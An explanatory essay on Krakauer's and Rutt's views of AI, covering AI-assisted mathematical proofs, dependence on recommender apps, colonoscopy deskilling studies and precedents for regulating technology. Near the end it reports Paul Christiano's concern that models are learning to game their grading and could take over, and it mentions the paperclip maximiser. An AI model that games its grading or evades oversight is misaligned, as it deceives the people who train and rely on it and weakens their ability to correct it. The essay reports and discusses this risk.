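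This definition differs from the one Krakauer gave Rutt in 2019 and is probably better, since it no longer counts a pocket calculator as intelligent. It also makes learning from little data part of intelligence, so the data gap now counts against the models. But the standard for the models has changed. In 2023, GPT-4 was faulted for being worse at arithmetic than an HP-35 calculator. By 2025, Krakauer and his co-authors were saying that language models would probably exceed people at many things, as calculators do, and that this wouldn't make them intelligent.

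One of their arguments looks weak. They describe an experiment in which monkeys and people learned by trial and error which symbols went together, and formed similar patterns of brain activity. People could also form the pattern within minutes if someone explained the rule to them. The three write that nobody has yet demonstrated this in a language model. But a chatbot's behaviour does change after a few sentences explaining the rules of an invented game, though evidence about what changes inside the network is missing.

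Krakauer was still critical in January 2026, when he complained to Rutt about "all this rubbish on LLMs" and said that people who treat intelligence as independent of any physical body are modern dualists. Rutt suggested that a machine able to find its own heuristics might be the "golden road" to artificial general intelligence, since language models simplify the world only by brute force. Krakauer thought this point was very important.

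### What AI discovered in 2026

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the mathematician Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported.

Then on 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, sets a tight limit on how far the number of primes below a given number can differ from a simple estimate. Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checkers. According to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis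 passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026), Alpöge steered the search, starting from a simpler version of the problem, and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

The claim that language models can't discover anything is therefore wrong. No library held either proof, and mathematicians had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years. The Riemann proof supports Rutt's view of combined systems, because it took a language model, a proof checker and a mathematician. The Erdős result weakens his reason for doubting that a model could match Einstein, because the conjecture is a problem in geometry. He may still be right about Einstein, who changed the questions that physicists asked, while these proofs answered questions that Riemann and Erdős had already posed.

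By Krakauer's 2019 definition, finding the Riemann proof showed great intelligence, because nobody could find such a proof by chance. His 2025 definition is harder to satisfy. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean. Alpöge tried to write a readable version, but Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that the attempt passed 250,000 pages and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". This seems a very clear case of doing more with more. Krakauer's distinction between prediction and understanding now applies to mathematics too, since mathematicians know that the hypothesis is true but can't yet say why.

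But one enormous proof doesn't show that language models always work this way. People could follow the Erdős proof well enough to check it themselves. First proofs are also often clumsy, and mathematicians commonly spend years shortening them. The obvious next step is to look for a small thing inside the huge thing that works, as Krakauer recommended to Rutt in 2023. If a model cut the Riemann proof down to fifty pages that a mathematician could learn from, it would be doing more with less, and Krakauer would have much less reason to call it merely capable.

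## Whether dependence or superintelligence is the danger to worry about

Krakauer's main fear about AI is that software will take over people's judgment a little at a time, with their consent. In *Nautilus* he wrote that he feared "an aggressive App, imperfect and partial, that diminishes autonomy", such as a health tracker that chooses its owner's lunch. He wasn't afraid of HAL, the computer that kills astronauts in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He compared the users of recommender systems to the Lotus Eaters in Homer's *Odyssey*, sailors who ate a delicious fruit, stopped wanting to go home, and wept when Odysseus forced them back to the ships.

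Krakauer told Sam Harris on Waking Up that the debate about superintelligence was distracting people from tools that were already affecting their brains, arguably for the worse. He didn't argue that superintelligence was impossible.

### Does a good recommendation reduce freedom?

Krakauer's examples in that interview were Netflix, which suggests films based on what he has already watched, and Amazon, which does the same with books. He said each suggestion narrows his choices while appearing to widen them. He also imagined an app that would use people's finances, address and political interests to tell them whom to vote for, better than they could decide themselves. He expected that within a decade people would hand over so many decisions that only "a tiny particle of freedom" would remain.

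Harris didn't see this as a loss of freedom. Before recommender systems, people wandered around a video shop and picked whatever cover caught their eye, and he thought a list that reliably beats chance takes nothing away from them. He worried more that people would come across only opinions they already held. Krakauer replied that he had no nostalgia for the old bookshops, most of which he said had terrible selections. He complained that companies use these powerful tools to make their customers predictable, when the tools could give people unprecedented freedom.

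Harris and Krakauer seem to mean different things by freedom. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin, whose influence on Krakauer came up on The Jim Rutt Show (2026), distinguished negative liberty, the absence of interference, from positive liberty, being in charge of one's own life. Netflix doesn't stop anyone from watching something else, so Harris is right about negative liberty. Krakauer is worried about positive liberty, because people who never practise choosing may get worse at it. That is plausible, but he offered no evidence, and one of his examples counts against him. He said Western men all dress alike because manufacturers find it cheaper to offer them little variety, which, if true, means people can lose variety without an algorithm.

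Something like Krakauer's voting app already existed. Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education has run the Wahl-O-Mat since 2002, and people used it more than 21 million times before the 2021 federal election. It asks users whether they agree with a few dozen political statements, then compares their answers with the parties' positions. Users still do much of the thinking, because they have to form an opinion on each statement. Krakauer's app would skip that step, so his worry applies much better to an app like his than to the Wahl-O-Mat.

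### Rutt's four risks

In 2023 Krakauer asked Rutt on The Jim Rutt Show whether he believed the talk of existential risk or thought it was a marketing ploy. Rutt thought there was some truth in both. He said people should consider a bundle of risks instead of a single one, and described four.

He took superintelligence seriously but didn't think it was close. He argued that evolution rarely produces more than is needed, so humans are probably only just above the threshold for general intelligence, and machines could go far beyond them. He mentioned the paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and that turns everything it can reach into them. He was glad that researchers were working on such problems, but he thought alarm about the 2023 models was mostly a way to raise money for that work.

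His second risk was that people would use ordinary AI to do harm. He gave the example of China, which he said was tracking Uyghurs using facial recognition and their data. Another risk was that AI would speed up an economy that already uses more than the planet can sustain. If humanity had 80 years to solve that problem, he said, cheaper mining and manufacturing might reduce that to 40.

Rutt called the remaining one the "idiocracy" risk, after a comedy film about a future in which people have forgotten how to do almost everything. Few Americans could grow their own food, he said, and some young people couldn't find their way home without a phone. If people stop learning intellectual skills because AI has them, a solar storm as large as the Carrington event could cut off the power for years and leave them helpless. (Rutt dated that storm to 1857, but it was in 1859.)

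This is very close to Krakauer's own worry, and the storm applies the removal test to a whole society. But the storm is a better argument about dependence on electricity than about dependence on AI. In a blackout lasting years, people would need to pump water and grow food, and most of them gave up those skills long before chatbots existed. The idiocracy risk is more convincing without the storm, since people may need to judge an AI's work even when there is no blackout.

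Rutt took the risk of dependence seriously in his own life. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Zak Stein on K-12 Education in the AI Era*, he recalled learning to fly in about 2013 and refusing to use satellite navigation. On a 200-mile solo flight, he kept a GPS unit in his bag and never looked at it. But he thought everyone has to decide which skills are worth the trouble, and he did not want to ruin his knuckles learning to make stone tools.

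Rutt told Stein, who writes about education, that people are in a "multipolar trap" over AI. Anyone who refuses to use it loses to competitors who do, so everybody adopts it, even if they would all be better off agreeing not to. Rutt said AI let him write code seven times faster. Unlike Krakauer's story of seductive apps, his argument explains how dependence could grow even if nobody wanted it.

### Filter the flood or ignore it

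Rutt suggested using more AI to counter one of AI's harms. By 2023 he had noticed a "flood of sludge", including fake news sites and better-written spam, caused by a roughly tenfold drop in the cost of producing such material. He proposed info agents, AI assistants that would deal with Facebook, Twitter and television on their owners' behalf. An agent would have a record of what its owner had watched and read, and on a busy day it might let through only five messages. People could also subscribe to each other's agents, and Rutt said he would pay $10 a month for Krakauer's. He compared the idea to the spam filters that had saved email.

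Krakauer objected that this meant "the outsourcing of human judgment". He uses no social media, an approach he said was cheap and very effective. He tells young students at the institute to forget all this rubbish and read physical books. Rutt agreed that this works but called Krakauer "a way outlier". Rutt himself gave up social media for six months every year.

Nobody seems to have run a removal test on an info agent, but it wouldn't be hard to design. Some people would use an agent for a year while others kept their ordinary feeds. Researchers would then take the agents away and ask everyone to find reliable information on an unfamiliar subject. The agent's users would probably do worse than people who had spent the year choosing books for themselves. But they might do no worse than people who had spent it on Facebook, because Facebook's software had also been choosing for its users, and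 for Facebook's benefit. The best argument for Rutt's idea is that most people have already handed over the judgment Krakauer wants to protect, and an agent that works for them could give some of it back.

How much skill a filtering agent takes away from its owner would depend on its design. A spam filter takes away very little, since most people can still recognise a fake prize. Choosing the five messages that matter today is much harder, and owners who never see the rejected ones can't notice when the agent chooses badly. An agent that showed what it had left out, and why, would give them some practice at choosing. Krakauer doesn't do all his own filtering, since publishers and reviewers have sorted the books before he sees them. His advice is good for someone who can follow it, but it doesn't help people whose jobs or friends are online.

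### What happened to the colonoscopists

The closest real test comes from medicine, where software also directs people's attention. During a colonoscopy, a doctor watches live video of the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software marks suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined what happened when doctors who had started using the software worked without it.

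Four Polish centres introduced the AI software in late 2021 and switched it on or off according to the date. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before with 648 that the same 19 doctors did without AI in the three months after. The doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the software was introduced and in 22.4% of those done without AI afterwards. The fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

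This looks like what Krakauer would predict, but the study wasn't randomised, and other things changed between the "before" and "after" periods. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that tired or hurried doctors might have missed more. He also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, noted that the study had no record of how long the doctors spent looking, which could greatly affect what they found.

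The study's numbers give another reason for doubt. With the software on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% before they had it. The difference could be chance, but the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the extra work may have affected everyone. Advanced adenomas matter most for preventing cancer, and the number found per colonoscopy hardly changed.

A larger study then found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres, so the two studies' percentages in the table aren't directly comparable.

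| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (Budzyń and colleagues) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Experienced (Pedersen and colleagues) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced (Pedersen and colleagues) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse after the software was gone. The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had it, but without it they did about as well as they had before, after adjustment for differences between patients. By then they had gained well over a year of practice, which could have hidden a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall of about five points, so the Norwegian study doesn't rule out an effect nearly as large as the Polish one.

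The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that the loss may be temporary. Doctors who are used to AI assistance may look less carefully on days without it, then recover once they stop using it altogether. This lapse of attention is a real danger to patients, but Krakauer's example of people who forget long division describes a more permanent loss.

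Even so, *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a survey of American health workers in which 77% of physicians feared losing skills by relying too much on AI. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon quoted in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), is less worried. He once feared that young surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he said, they no longer need to, because better technology lets them deal with many complications without open surgery. His answer depends on the technology continuing to work, which is what Krakauer questioned.

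### Cars, bombs and recombinant DNA

Krakauer thinks people have handled dangerous technology well in the past and should learn from how they did it. He told The Jim Rutt Show that molecular biologists met at Asilomar within a few years of the invention of recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, and restrained themselves without regulation. Nuclear treaties followed the Cuban missile crisis. Deaths per mile driven in the United States have fallen by 95% in a century, thanks to measures such as traffic lights, seat belts and driving tests. He wanted small, fairly unobjectionable rules of this kind for AI and called the more drastic proposals ridiculous.

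The figure for cars is right. Americans suffered about 24 road deaths per 100 million miles in 1921 and about 1.3 in 2023. But they also drove far more, and the number of people killed each year roughly quadrupled by its peak in 1972. Many of the safety improvements were compulsory, and carmakers resisted one of them, mandatory airbags, for about two decades.

The other two cases also relied on binding rules. Biologists voluntarily paused some experiments in 1974, before the Asilomar meeting of 1975. But in 1976 the National Institutes of Health made their recommendations a condition of its funding, which few American laboratories could do without. The first American plan for international control of nuclear weapons failed in 1946. The first treaty limiting nuclear tests came in 1963, after the superpowers had nearly gone to war, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 depends on inspections.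 Krakauer's precedents are good evidence that regulation can work, but they support stricter rules than he asked for.

Rutt replied that AI is moving much faster than cars or even the atomic bomb, that the methods are already published, and that the costs are tiny. He thought the bomb had cost about $300 billion in today's money, while anyone could adapt a small language model for $1,000. His figure for the bomb is roughly ten times too high, since the Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion at the time, or perhaps $35 billion now. Small models also aren't the ones that might take over the world. The most powerful models need enormous data centres, which a government can find much more easily than a basement laboratory. But Rutt was right about the speed. In 2023 he allowed that progress in language models might be about to level off, and three years later one helped to prove the Riemann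 hypothesis.

Speed matters because most of Krakauer's precedents involved learning from accidents. Engineers made cars safer by studying thousands of crashes, none of which threatened everybody. Harris had raised a similar point in 2016, when he said new technology could give one person the power to destroy the species. Although Krakauer answered that this was largely a difference of degree, like that between cavalry and machine guns, people can learn from a disaster only if some of them survive it.

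In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, told a Toronto audience that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). This is one expert's forecast, and nobody can check it in advance, but his reason concerns systems that companies are building now. Training rewards models for scoring well, and he worries that they are learning to game the grading instead of helping people. This makes it harder to dismiss the danger as science fiction, as Krakauer did, or as distant, as Rutt did.

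It also connects the two dangers. If models are learning to game their grading, people need to be able to notice, and those who rely on AI to check AI may gradually lose that ability. Even a temporary loss of skill, like the one the Polish doctors may have had, would matter if it came at the wrong moment. Krakauer treated dependence as the real problem and superintelligence as a distraction from it, but dependence would make a dangerous superintelligence much harder to stop.

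Later that month Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making the model act as its developers intend). Like the biologists' pause, this delay was voluntary, but the biologists asked every laboratory in the world to stop, while Anthropic acted alone. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. This is another example of Rutt's multipolar trap, and escaping it would take rules that bind all the leading companies.
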